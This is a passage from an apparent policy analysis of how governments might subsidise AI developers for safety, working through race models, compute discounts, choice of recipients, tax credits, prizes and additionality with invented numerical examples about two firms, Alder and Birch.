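where *B* is how productive the developer is and *β* is how quickly extra computing power improves performance. The rest of its computing power, *X*ₛ, goes into safety, and its odds of avoiding disaster are, as before, *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*). A higher *θ* means a stronger safety-performance tradeoff.

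A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If Alder's performance is 3 and Birch's is 1, Alder wins three times out of four. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case the prize is destroyed and every developer also loses an amount *d*. Jensen and colleagues solve the model both when any developer can independently cause a disaster and when only the winner can.

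### When cheaper computing power lowers safety

A developer that pays less for computing power buys more of it, for both purposes. Multiplying both amounts by *c* multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so quadrupling computing power doubles performance. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling all inputs multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by about 1.19, so odds of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1. If *θ* is 1.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.84, and they worsen to 7.6 to 1. In the second case, the developer has twice as much computing power for safety, but its more capable system needs more than twice as much to keep the odds from falling.

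Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold holds after identical developers have adjusted to one another. Lowering the price for all of them reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and increases it if *θ* is smaller.

An invented race between Alder and Birch shows the size of the effect. The prize is 10 billion dollars, a disaster costs each company another 1 billion, and risks are independent. (Computing power is in units that cost 10 billion dollars at full price, *B* is 1, and *A* is 20.2 when *θ* is 0.5 and 4 when *θ* is 1.5, so that both versions start with the same danger.)

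| Chance of disaster | *θ* = 0.5 | *θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay full price | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Alder pays half price | 23.5% | 25.2% |
| Both pay half price | 22.3% | 26.3% |

Because the companies start out identical, a small discount for one changes the danger in the same direction as the same discount for both would, but by about half as much. A government therefore needs to know whether *θ* is above or below the threshold before it offers even a small discount.

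There is little evidence on how safety changes with computing power. Jensen and colleagues cite tests in which harmlessness improved steadily as computing power increased, but note that researchers have studied this relationship far less for safety than for performance. Those tests also measured how models behave in conversation, which may be a poor guide to the cost of controlling much more capable systems.

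### Small and large subsidies for one developer

When *θ* is high, increasing the discount for a single developer first raises the danger and then lowers it. The next table continues the example with *θ* at 1.5 and Birch always paying full price.

| Alder's discount | Alder's chance of winning | Chance that Alder's system causes a disaster | Chance that Birch's does | Chance of any disaster | Cost to the government (billion dollars) |
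|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 24.6% | 0 |
| 50% | 56% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 25.2% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 69% | 12.4% | 14.5% | 25.1% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 9.5% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 40 |

At half price, Alder builds a more capable system that is about as safe as before. Birch, now behind, gives up some safety to limit the damage to its chances. Most of the added danger comes from Birch, which received no subsidy.

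With a much larger discount, Alder is so far ahead that more performance would barely improve its chance of winning, so it puts most of its nearly free computing power into safety. But the discount has to reach about 94 per cent before the danger returns to its original level. At that discount, the subsidy costs the government nearly 9 billion dollars, almost as much as the prize.

Jensen and colleagues found that a low enough price for one developer can push the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. This requires *d* to be above zero, meaning developers lose something besides the prize in a disaster. Otherwise, a rival with almost no chance of winning would have almost no reason to keep its system safe. Even with a positive *d*, Birch is more dangerous at a 99 per cent discount than before the subsidy.

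The result also depends on the prize being a fixed size. A developer that valued performance for its own sake, perhaps because it wanted advanced AI sooner, might use the cheap computing power to improve performance even if it had no serious competitor left.

### Paying the more productive developer

A government that can afford only a modest subsidy has to choose who receives it. Jensen and colleagues compared developers that differ in *B*, so that one gets more performance from the same computing power. In their example, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidised developer pays half price.

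When risks are independent and *θ* is low, paying the less productive developer is better. Both developers are willing to invest in safety in this case, and the main danger is that the less productive one will cut corners if it falls further behind. A subsidy that narrows the gap reduces its incentive to do so.

When *θ* is high enough, it is better to subsidize the more productive developer. Safety is then expensive for any company that also wants to compete, so two evenly matched companies would both neglect it. Widening the leader's advantage eases the competitive pressure on it, which lets it invest more in safety. The weaker company has a strong reason to cut corners with or without a subsidy.

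However, paying the better recipient may still be worse than paying nobody. At the highest values of *θ* in the illustration, paying nobody was best and paying only the leader came second, ahead of paying only the weaker company or paying both.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, the more productive developer is the better one to subsidize whenever *θ* is above −1. This includes every case in which performance makes safety harder, and some in which it makes safety easier.

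### Paying the more cautious developer

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing the developer that takes safety most seriously can be the wrong choice, depending on what makes that developer cautious.

A developer may be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. In the model, such a developer believes that *A*, the productivity of safety work, is low, while a complacent rival believes that *A* is high and expects a little safety work to be enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to pay the cautious developer, because the complacent one would spend very little of the subsidy on safety. If the beliefs are closer together, or if any developer can cause a disaster, paying the cautious developer is not always better.

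A developer may instead be cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost Alder 10 billion dollars on top of the lost prize, but still cost Birch only 1 billion. Everything else is as before, with *θ* at 1.5.

| Who pays half price | Chance that Alder's system causes a disaster | Chance that Birch's does | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.9% | 12.5% | 19.4% |
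| Alder, the more cautious | 8.1% | 13.3% | 20.3% |
| Birch, the less cautious | 7.8% | 12.4% | 19.2% |

When Alder gets the discount, Birch falls behind and cuts corners on safety. When Birch gets it instead, Birch is under less pressure and becomes slightly safer, and Alder doesn't respond recklessly because it has too much to lose. The two discounts cost the government about the same.

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a set of working notes on the model, reports the same pattern across many settings. The pattern held even when the cautious developer was also better at producing safety, a result the notes describe as counterintuitive. There were exceptions. A cautious developer that was also more productive was the better recipient over a middle range of *θ*, but that range shrank as the difference in caution grew.

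According to the notes, the pattern may result from the assumption that every developer always has a reason to compete at least a little. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a team that knows it cannot win stops competing and poses no danger. If rivals behaved that way, giving a cautious developer a large advantage would look much better.

The example also shows that Birch can become safer when Alder does. Birch's chance of causing a disaster was 13.2 per cent when both companies stood to lose 1 billion dollars, and 12.5 per cent when Alder stood to lose 10 billion. A more cautious Alder holds back on performance, which puts less pressure on Birch. Cheaper computing power, however, makes Alder a stronger competitor, and Birch became more dangerous at every discount in the table. Rivals may therefore respond better to a subsidy that makes the recipient more careful than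 to one that makes it more powerful, which is a reason to attach conditions.

### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues studied only unconditional support, so their warnings about modest subsidies do not apply directly to a payment that a developer receives only if its systems are safer.

They also did not prove their four main findings, because the equations are too complicated to solve in general. Instead, they tested each finding by computing the equilibrium at a finite number of settings, concentrating on those they considered likely. They call the findings "robust observations about the model's behavior", but exceptions could exist at settings they did not try.

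Firms in the model can't enter or leave the race. In practice, a subsidy for Alder might drive Birch out and remove the danger from Birch's systems. It might also attract new developers who hope to be subsidised next. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the number of firms can determine whether extra resources raise or lower the risk, so entry and exit could reverse the model's result.

Finally, the developers in the model make all their decisions at once and know each other's productivity and beliefs. A real developer can watch what a subsidised rival does and respond later.

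### How rivals respond in newer models

Research from 2026 has looked more closely at rivals' responses, mostly by asking what they do when one developer slows down.

In Gan's model of three developers, each starts by using half of its computing power for capability research. If one cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent. If it cuts its share to 10 per cent, the others cut theirs to 46 per cent.

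How a rival responds to a small slowdown depends on how much of its value is at stake in the race. When Alder slows, its rivals become more likely to win. If the prize makes up most of what a rival stands to gain, extra speed now helps it proportionally less, so it slows too. If most of its value is safe whoever wins, extra speed becomes more rewarding, so it speeds up.

With *N* developers, rivals respond to a payment for restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps without winning. The threshold is 3 times that value for three developers, 8 times for four and 15 times for five. The payment is therefore more likely to backfire when more developers are competing.

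Developers in Gan's model don't choose how much to spend on safety, but the model shows how they might respond to better safety methods, such as a technique that a subsidised developer publishes. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive for everyone and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and this faster racing cancels a quarter of the benefit, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent.

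*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

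In this model, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, even if the leader pauses. After that, both may hold back. A government that paid the leader to pause might therefore see no response from the follower for some time, even if the payment was working. In the middle range, where either racing or restraint is possible, such a payment might also shift expectations towards restraint, although Fudenberg and Koh do not model subsidies.

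They also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points to a similar problem. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which makes stopping a strategic complement. But if firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping another will stop first.

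The laboratory evidence fits the idea that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but made a setback more likely. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

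The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. Also, the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the response in Jensen and colleagues' model but provides little evidence about its size.

### Choosing recipients when choices are complements or substitutes

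Economists have studied the choice of recipients in more general settings, and their advice changes with the way participants respond to each other.

Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, studied projects that succeed only if enough participants invest. Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, could test each other's models for dangerous flaws, but the scheme works only if both take part. Taking part costs each of them $12 million. If the scheme works, it is worth $16 million to Alder and $24 million to Birch.

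Each company would join if it were sure the other would. Alder needs to be at least 75 per cent confident that Birch will join, since 12 is 75 per cent of 16, and Birch needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that Alder will. Under a standard rule for such games, both will join only if the two percentages add up to no more than 100. They add up to 125, so under this rule the companies will not both join.

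If a government paid Alder 4 million dollars, Alder would need to be only 50 per cent confident that Birch would join before joining itself. Paying Birch instead would take 6 million, because Birch would have to be willing to join at 25 per cent confidence. Alder is cheaper to pay even though it cares less about the scheme's success, because Birch, which cares more, responds strongly once Alder seems likely to join. Either payment costs less than the 12 million needed to make one company join regardless of what it expects the other to do.

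In the general version, the best recipients have a large effect on the project and depend little on whether others take part. Shopping centres follow this rule when they give department stores cheap rent, because department stores draw customers to the smaller shops but rely little on the customers those shops attract.

For a joint safety scheme, this suggests paying a developer whose participation matters a great deal to the others but who gains little from the scheme. That may well be one of the less cautious developers. But the general result assumes many participants, each too small to affect the outcome alone, and the development of advanced AI is led by a few large companies.

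*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) covers both complements and substitutes. With complements, each company might add half a safety team for every team the other adds. If a subsidy leads Alder to add one team, Birch adds half a team, Alder adds another quarter in response, and so on. Alder ends up with 1.33 extra teams and Birch with 0.67, or two in all. In a larger group, the best recipients are the companies that most influence others, especially others that are influential themselves.

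Now suppose each company cuts half a team for every team the other adds. The same subsidy gives Alder 1.33 extra teams, but Birch cuts 0.67, so the total rises by only 0.67. If the government subsidised both equally, each company's gain would weaken the other's reason to invest. In such cases, Galeotti and colleagues advise encouraging one participant and discouraging its neighbour, so that the two responses reinforce each other.

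That would be poor advice if any developer could cause a disaster on its own, because a government would then want Birch to keep its safety teams. The planner in their model can gain from making the participants' actions very unequal because it maximises their combined welfare, which in the main examples depends on the squares of those actions. Concentrating safety on one company makes more sense if only the winner can cause a disaster and that company is very likely to win.

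### Rivals outside the scheme

Some developers are hard to cover with a national subsidy. A government is unlikely to pay companies in a rival country, and might be unable to check their work if it did. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, somebody else can remove the safeguards even if the developer meets a safety condition.

If developers' risks are independent, unpaid rivals limit what a subsidy can achieve. Suppose three developers each avoid disaster with probability 0.9. If a government makes two of them perfectly safe, the overall chance of disaster is still 10 per cent. If the third then cuts corners until its own probability of avoiding disaster falls to 0.729 (0.9³), society is no safer than before. Unpaid rivals limit the subsidy much less if only the winner can cause a disaster and they are unlikely to win.

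Subsidizing every developer in one country does not solve this problem. A subsidy for every American company still helps a foreign developer's competitors. If the subsidy pays for computing power, the foreign developer falls behind just as Birch did.

A government may still be able to raise a foreign developer's costs, for example by restricting chip exports. In the working notes on Jensen and colleagues' model, a higher price for either developer increased safety when *θ* was 1.5 and reduced it when *θ* was 0.5. Export controls could therefore make a foreign developer more or less dangerous, depending on the same uncertain tradeoff that determines whether a discount is safe.

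Foreign companies can still copy published safety methods without an agreement between governments. But these methods may not help much against people who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. In Gan's model, better safety methods also encourage faster racing.

In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace best for the developers as a group. In practice, developers release findings late and keep some private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A single open-weight developer competing with secretive ones would not remove the reward for being first.

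### A subsidy that creates a dominant firm

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the subsidies that work best nearly end the competition. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reports that safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, and can be especially low when the leader is only slightly ahead. A government that followed this advice would be using public money to create a near-monopoly.

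The model omits the usual harms of monopoly because it has no customers or prices. A dominant developer could charge more and would have less reason to improve its products.

Dominance does not make the developer care about outsiders either. In the model, the favoured developer gets computing power almost free, so even a modest concern for its own losses is enough to make it very safe. If the government later withdrew the discount, the developer would again have to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people. Demand from business customers might not keep its safety spending up, since the lone supplier in Tsoy's model can underinvest even in the everyday safety they want.

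Withdrawing the discount could also be difficult. Once a subsidy has made one company dominant, its rivals may be too weak to replace it, and the company would have little reason to believe a threat to stop paying. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that presenting AI as a matter of national competitiveness already shields companies from regulation and helps make them too strategically important to fail. A company in that position could demand better terms or looser safety requirements.

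Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government efforts to slow AI development fear that intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Selective subsidies are particularly open to this objection because established companies are the easiest for a government to identify as leaders, and Jensen and colleagues' model implies that a government should pay the leader when the safety-performance tradeoff is strong.

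## Tying the payment to safety

Jensen and colleagues found that an unconditional discount on computing power can make an AI race more dangerous. A conditional payment is meant to avoid this by requiring the developer to deliver safety in return. How well this works depends on the size of the payment, what the government pays for, and what the developer does with its own money once it receives public money.

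### The smallest payment that works

A developer will accept a safety standard if the payment is at least

*cost of compliance* − *own benefit* + *business lost to rivals that don't comply*

Suppose meeting the standard would cost Alder 60 million dollars a year and save it 20 million in accidents and lawsuits. Alder would also lose 30 million in profit because some customers would prefer Birch's faster, less restricted model. Alder therefore needs a subsidy of 60 − 20 + 30 = 70 million dollars a year.

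If the 30 million moves from Alder to Birch, Birch has to give it up again to comply, so Birch may not be cheaper to persuade even though it would no longer face a less careful rival. The table shows how each company's yearly profit changes, before any payment.

| | Birch doesn't comply | Birch complies |
|---|---|---|
| Alder doesn't comply | No change | Alder +$30 million, Birch −$70 million |
| Alder complies | Alder −$70 million, Birch +$30 million | Alder −$40 million, Birch −$40 million |

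Once Alder complies, Birch would gain 30 million by not complying and lose 40 million by complying. It therefore also needs 70 million to comply, and the government pays 140 million in all. If there is a third company, Cedar, and each company that complies loses 15 million to every rival that doesn't, all three still need 70 million each, whatever order they join in.

The government could pay much less by offering Alder and Birch a contract that takes effect only if both sign. Birch would then gain no customers by refusing, because Alder would not be bound either. Each company would need only 40 million, or 80 million in all. The drawback is that the scheme fails if either company refuses. If Cedar stayed outside, Alder and Birch would each lose 15 million to it and would each need 55 million.

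Even with separate contracts, the second developer costs less if the first one's compliance changes its costs, its benefits or the business at stake.

- If Birch can copy safety methods that Alder has published, its cost of compliance might fall from 60 to 35 million dollars. It then needs 45 million.
- If customers start asking every developer for the assurance that Alder offers, Birch's own benefit might rise from 20 to 45 million. It again needs 45 million.
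- If Birch is short of chips, it might be able to serve only 10 million dollars' worth of Alder's unhappy customers, while the rest wait for a place. Once Birch complies too, they have nothing to wait for and go back to Alder. Birch gives up only 10 million and needs 50 million.

People may also be more inclined to match a rival's care than this arithmetic implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a laboratory race in which an unsafe choice earned a player 1.4 points more per round whatever the opponent did. Yet among players who had just chosen safely and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This is an association, and the opponent's move may not have caused it.

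### Rewards and sanctions in a race

Alder would also need less money if somebody slowed Birch down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for careful developers with sanctions on careless ones.

In the model, two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. A careful developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

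If the prize is large enough, the other costs and earnings hardly matter. The earnings below are multiples of what each of two careful developers earns per round.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 1 | 0 |
| Careless developer | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But care spreads only if it earns more than carelessness against an even mix of careful and careless rivals, which requires 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers are one and a half times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the two thresholds for *p* are 0.33 and 0.78.

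| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Developers need a push only in the middle range. But the lower boundary of that range is far too high for AI, because the model counts only the developer's own losses from a disaster. If outsiders also lost nine times the value of the prize, the boundary would drop from 33 to about 3 per cent.

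The rewards and sanctions in the model come from other developers, not from a state. A careful developer gives up some of its own speed to change its rival's. It can reward a careful rival by sharing staff or knowledge, or punish a careless one by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it.

If a reward slows the giver by *a* and speeds up the recipient by *g*, the upper boundary becomes 1 − (1 + *g* − *a*)/(3*s*). The boundary doesn't change if the reward slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient. With *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, it falls from 0.78 to 0.67, and two careful developers who reward each other move at speed 1.5, as fast as a careless one.

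Sanctions are usually at least as effective in the middle range, and they can work even when they hurt the punisher as much as the target. But below the lower boundary, effective sanctions suppress fast development that is beneficial in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

Rewards avoid this because they die out where the risk is low. A developer that helps its careful rivals slows itself down, so it loses to careful developers that accept help and give none. Those developers then lose to careless ones, which is the preferred outcome in the model when the risk is low.

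A government's rewards would not die out in this way, because paying them doesn't make the government fall behind in the race. A large enough subsidy could keep developers slow and careful even where the danger did not justify it. Public subsidies therefore may not share the immunity to over-regulation that rewards between rivals have.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be stronger once the risk is known to be high. That advice makes sense if the main mistake to avoid is slowing harmless innovation. It is less convincing where outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, because tolerating carelessness could then be a far worse mistake.

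A later design punishes only developers who voluntarily promised to be safe and then broke the promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that this greatly reduced carelessness in the middle range without over-regulation below it. A conditional subsidy could work in much the same way. Developers could decline it, but any that took the money and broke the conditions would have to repay it with a penalty.

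Newer models add a public institution that pays for incentives. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), the institution divides a fixed budget between rewarding participants who join an agreement and either rewarding those who keep it or punishing those who break it. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) distinguishes the incentive that costs an institution least from the one that is best for society, but it studies general games of cooperation, not an AI race. Someone also has to find out who broke a promise, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers, as a soft form of regulation.

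*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, a limitation that applies to all of this work. If second place also pays well, smaller rewards should be enough to encourage safety.

### What the government pays for

A government can base the subsidy on the safety work a developer does, on how much it spends on that work, or on whether its system becomes safer. This choice determines who loses money if the work fails.

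| Design | What earns the payment | Who bears the loss if the work fails | How to make it selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A plan for safety work | The government | Choose among applicants |
| Tax credit with recapture | Safety spending | Both, and the developer repays the credit after a serious failure | Limit it to certain developers or models |
| Milestone prize | Being first to reach a set level of safety | The developers | Pay only the winner, or restrict entry |
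| Computing discount for passing an audit | A model that passes | The developer | Offer the discount to chosen developers |
| Preference in procurement or permits | A product that meets a standard | The developer | Choose one or a few suppliers |

Rehse and colleagues distinguish "push" funding, such as grants, which pays for inputs, from "pull" funding, such as milestone prizes, which pays for results. Under their plan, the European Union would fix the prize for each milestone in advance, and developers who lost the race to one milestone could compete for the next. The milestones would cover performance as well as safety, because a model that refused every request would be safe but useless.

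AI developers raised billions of dollars partly because they could show that more data and larger models predictably improved performance. Drawing on this example, Rehse and colleagues hope that a series of safety milestones would lead developers to find similarly predictable ways to improve safety.

A prize can cost as much as paying every developer. If three equally capable developers would each spend 70 million dollars trying to win, each has a one in three chance, so the prize has to be 210 million dollars, the same as the cost of paying all three. The government gets three attempts for its money and pays nothing if they all fail. But a developer with no hope of coming first won't try, and its models may be the ones that most need improving.

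To set the reward, the government has to find out how much developers need, which they have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues suggest asking a random selection of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for advanced AI chips. Each developer then has to buy chips at the price named by another developer whose minimum reward was similar.

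Suppose Alder needs 70 million dollars and values a chip at 30,000. If it claims to need 100 million, the organisers match it with a company that does need 100 million and values a chip at 40,000 because its plan is more expensive. Alder then overpays by 10,000 dollars per chip, so the lie costs it 10 million dollars on 1,000 chips.

This would work better with many developers than with a few. If Alder's answer could push the reward up by 30 million dollars, and Alder had an even chance of winning, the lie would be worth 15 million and cost only 10 million. A handful of companies could also agree to inflate their answers. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They consider rough estimates good enough and would rather set a reward too high than too low.

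A prize-winning model also has to replace the less safe ones the winner is selling, or the public gains little. Each milestone in the plan would give the EU access to a model with a certain level of safety, and the rules could require developers to publish their models so that others can use the techniques. But publishing a model carries a risk, because anyone can then remove its safeguards.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money to pay for public safety work. According to the tax scholar Narotzki's review of an earlier draft, qualifying spending would include alignment research, tests against malicious attacks, tools for interpreting models, and staff training. A developer whose system later caused a significant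 safety failure would have to repay benefits it had received. The draft also proposed tax surcharges for preventable risks.

Recapture ties a payment for spending to results, but only weakly. If Alder has received 120 million dollars in credits and must repay them after a serious failure, extra care that cuts the chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent reduces its expected repayment by only 6 million dollars. A developer bankrupted by a disaster could not repay anything, and the threat of repayment would give solvent developers a new reason to hide failures. Narotzki adds that companies might move abroad to escape the penalties.

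Arbel's wider programme, which he calls catalytic regulation, is a set of rewards that channel market forces towards safety. One is a tax credit of perhaps 10 per cent for customers who use certified AI services. The credit is especially attractive because it also reaches foreign developers. Arbel argues that American tax advantages for efficient appliances and cars led manufacturers in Korea and Japan to redesign their products to qualify.

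Part of such a credit would go to the developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a subsidy on access to AI models, in which the government pays part of the licence fee and the developer can change its price in response. If a certified developer raised its price from 100 to 105 dollars, a customer with a 10 per cent credit would pay 94.50 dollars, and the developer would capture almost half of the 10.50-dollar subsidy. In the same model, the subsidy increases use, which could cancel out some of the gain in safety.

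Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which developers that lead on safety would get priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and simpler compliance. Preference in procurement tends to be selective even when every developer may apply, because a contract can be large enough to support one safe developer but not two. A contract that brings 70 million dollars in profit is just enough to make Alder comply. If Birch complied too and they shared the contract, each would get 35 million, half of what it needs.

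Arbel suggests a much cheaper option, a presidential safety award for perhaps three organisations a year, modelled on the Baldrige award for quality in American business. One official analysis put the Baldrige award's benefits at 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace safety programme whose participants had about half the average injury rate of their industries. Both figures may overstate the schemes' benefits, since well-run companies are the most likely to take part.

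**Computing power.** A 10 per cent discount on 700 million dollars of computing power is worth as much to Alder as 70 million dollars in cash. Like the rewards in Han and colleagues' model, it also speeds up development, which lets a careful developer keep up with a careless one. But it helps Alder build a more powerful system than the one that earned the discount. The audit therefore has to cover the models that Alder trains with the discounted computing power, and the discount has to stop if one of them fails.

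Governments have begun to build the auditing system that such a discount would need. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), California in September 2026 enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. In July, six members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit auditors of the most powerful models.

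### Paying only for extra safety

A subsidy may pay mostly for safety work that developers would have done anyway, even if they meet all its conditions. Suppose a developer spends 500 million dollars a year on safety, and a 20 per cent tax credit leads it to spend 600 million. The government could apply the credit to the full 600 million or only to the 100 million increase.

| | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
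|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | $120 million | $20 million |
| Public cost of each extra dollar of safety | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| Share of subsidised work that is additional | One sixth | All of it |
| Safety spending that the developer pays for itself | $480 million | $580 million |

Under both schemes, the developer receives 20 cents for the last dollar it spends, so it has the same reason to spend it. The extra 100 million dollars under the first scheme pays for work the developer would have done anyway.

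A jump from 500 to 600 million dollars may also be optimistic. In Tsoy's model, if doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, a 20 per cent cut in the price of training leads a company to buy about 12 per cent more of it. Spending would then rise to about 559 million, and a credit on all of it would cost 112 million for 59 million of extra safety spending.

A credit on the increase in safety spending is cheaper, but the government needs to know what the developer would have spent without it. Last year's spending is a poor guide when safety work is growing quickly, as it was at OpenAI in 2026. If this developer would have raised its spending from 500 million to 580 million dollars anyway, the credit still costs 20 million and buys only 20 million of extra work.

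Using last year's spending as the baseline also weakens the incentive. Suppose the developer spends an extra 1 million dollars this year only. Its credit rises by 200,000 dollars this year and falls by 200,000 next year, because the baseline has risen. At 5 per cent interest, having that money a year early is worth less than 10,000 dollars, so the effective subsidy rate is about 1 per cent instead of 20. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less accurate every year.

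Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 per cent credit for developers that spend more on safety than in the previous year. The group's worked example, in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, applies the credit to all 40 million dollars of an invented company's qualifying spending, not just to the increase. Under this awkward rule, a developer that raised its spending from 500 to 501 million dollars would earn a credit of about 125 million dollars for 1 million of extra work, while one that held its spending at 500 million would get nothing.

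The same example treats the resulting 10 million dollars as income on which the company pays no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, that would save the company only 2.1 million dollars, about 5 per cent of its safety spending. A true credit would take the full 10 million off its tax bill. Haykel also notes that a developer making a loss has no tax bill to reduce, and suggests that it could take the credit as cash or sell it to another company.

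Additionality is a particular problem for selective schemes. Paying a developer that already meets the standard buys no additional safety, so the government gets more for its money by paying one that doesn't. But if developers expect the money to go to the least safe among them, each has a reason to delay improvements until the government offers to pay for them. A government could reduce this incentive to delay by judging applicants on their record from before it announced the scheme.

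### How safety money can pay for capability

Suppose Alder plans to spend $500 million of its own money on safety and then receives a $100 million grant for safety research. It spends the whole grant on safety researchers and can document this, but it also cuts its own safety budget to $420 million. Total safety spending rises by only $20 million, and Alder has $80 million more for capability. Families in India and Zambia similarly spent less on their children's education after schools received grants.

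A tax credit can have this effect even when it increases safety. If the credit applies to all safety spending, the developer in the table does 100 million dollars' worth of extra safety work, but its own contribution falls from 500 to 480 million, and it can spend the other 20 million on chips. If the credit applies only to the increase, the developer's own contribution rises by 80 million, which leaves less for everything else.

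Arbel doubts that companies would go to much trouble to divert a modest subsidy, because they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability. This is plausible for a developer that can raise as much money as it likes. It has presumably funded every capability project it expects to pay off, so another 80 million dollars may change little. But diverting the subsidy would take little trouble, because a company could do it through ordinary budgeting.

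The argument also works less well for chips and skilled researchers, which developers can't always buy more of. Arbel recalls that OpenAI publicly committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured to a safety team, but later gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent. Money was not the main obstacle in that case. Arbel's model for changing how a rich company uses its next team or batch of chips is the orphan drug credit, which rewards American companies for developing treatments for rare diseases.

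A grant could require Alder to keep its own contribution at 500 million dollars, and to report staff and computing power as well as cash. If the government instead paid Alder 70 million dollars only when Alder's models met the standard, it wouldn't need these accounts, because it wouldn't matter which budget funded the work. But the government would need a standard that Alder would not have met anyway, and a test that Alder couldn't pass without becoming safer.

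### Public schemes in late 2026

The United States government tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased systems. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Neither report mentions payments to developers.

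European and Japanese support has mostly gone to computing power. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* classes both the EU's AI Factories and Japan's programme as schemes for computing access and infrastructure. Rehse and colleagues reviewed the EU's other funds in December 2024 and found money for AI in general and for business adoption, but none specifically for making generative AI safer. The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition for start-ups, did not focus on safety either. The terms of these programmes may have changed since.

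Proposals in the United States tend to impose duties on developers, and few appear to offer payments. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside reviews. Once such a law required every large developer to undergo reviews, paying Alder to do so would add nothing, so a subsidy would have to reward safety above the legal minimum.

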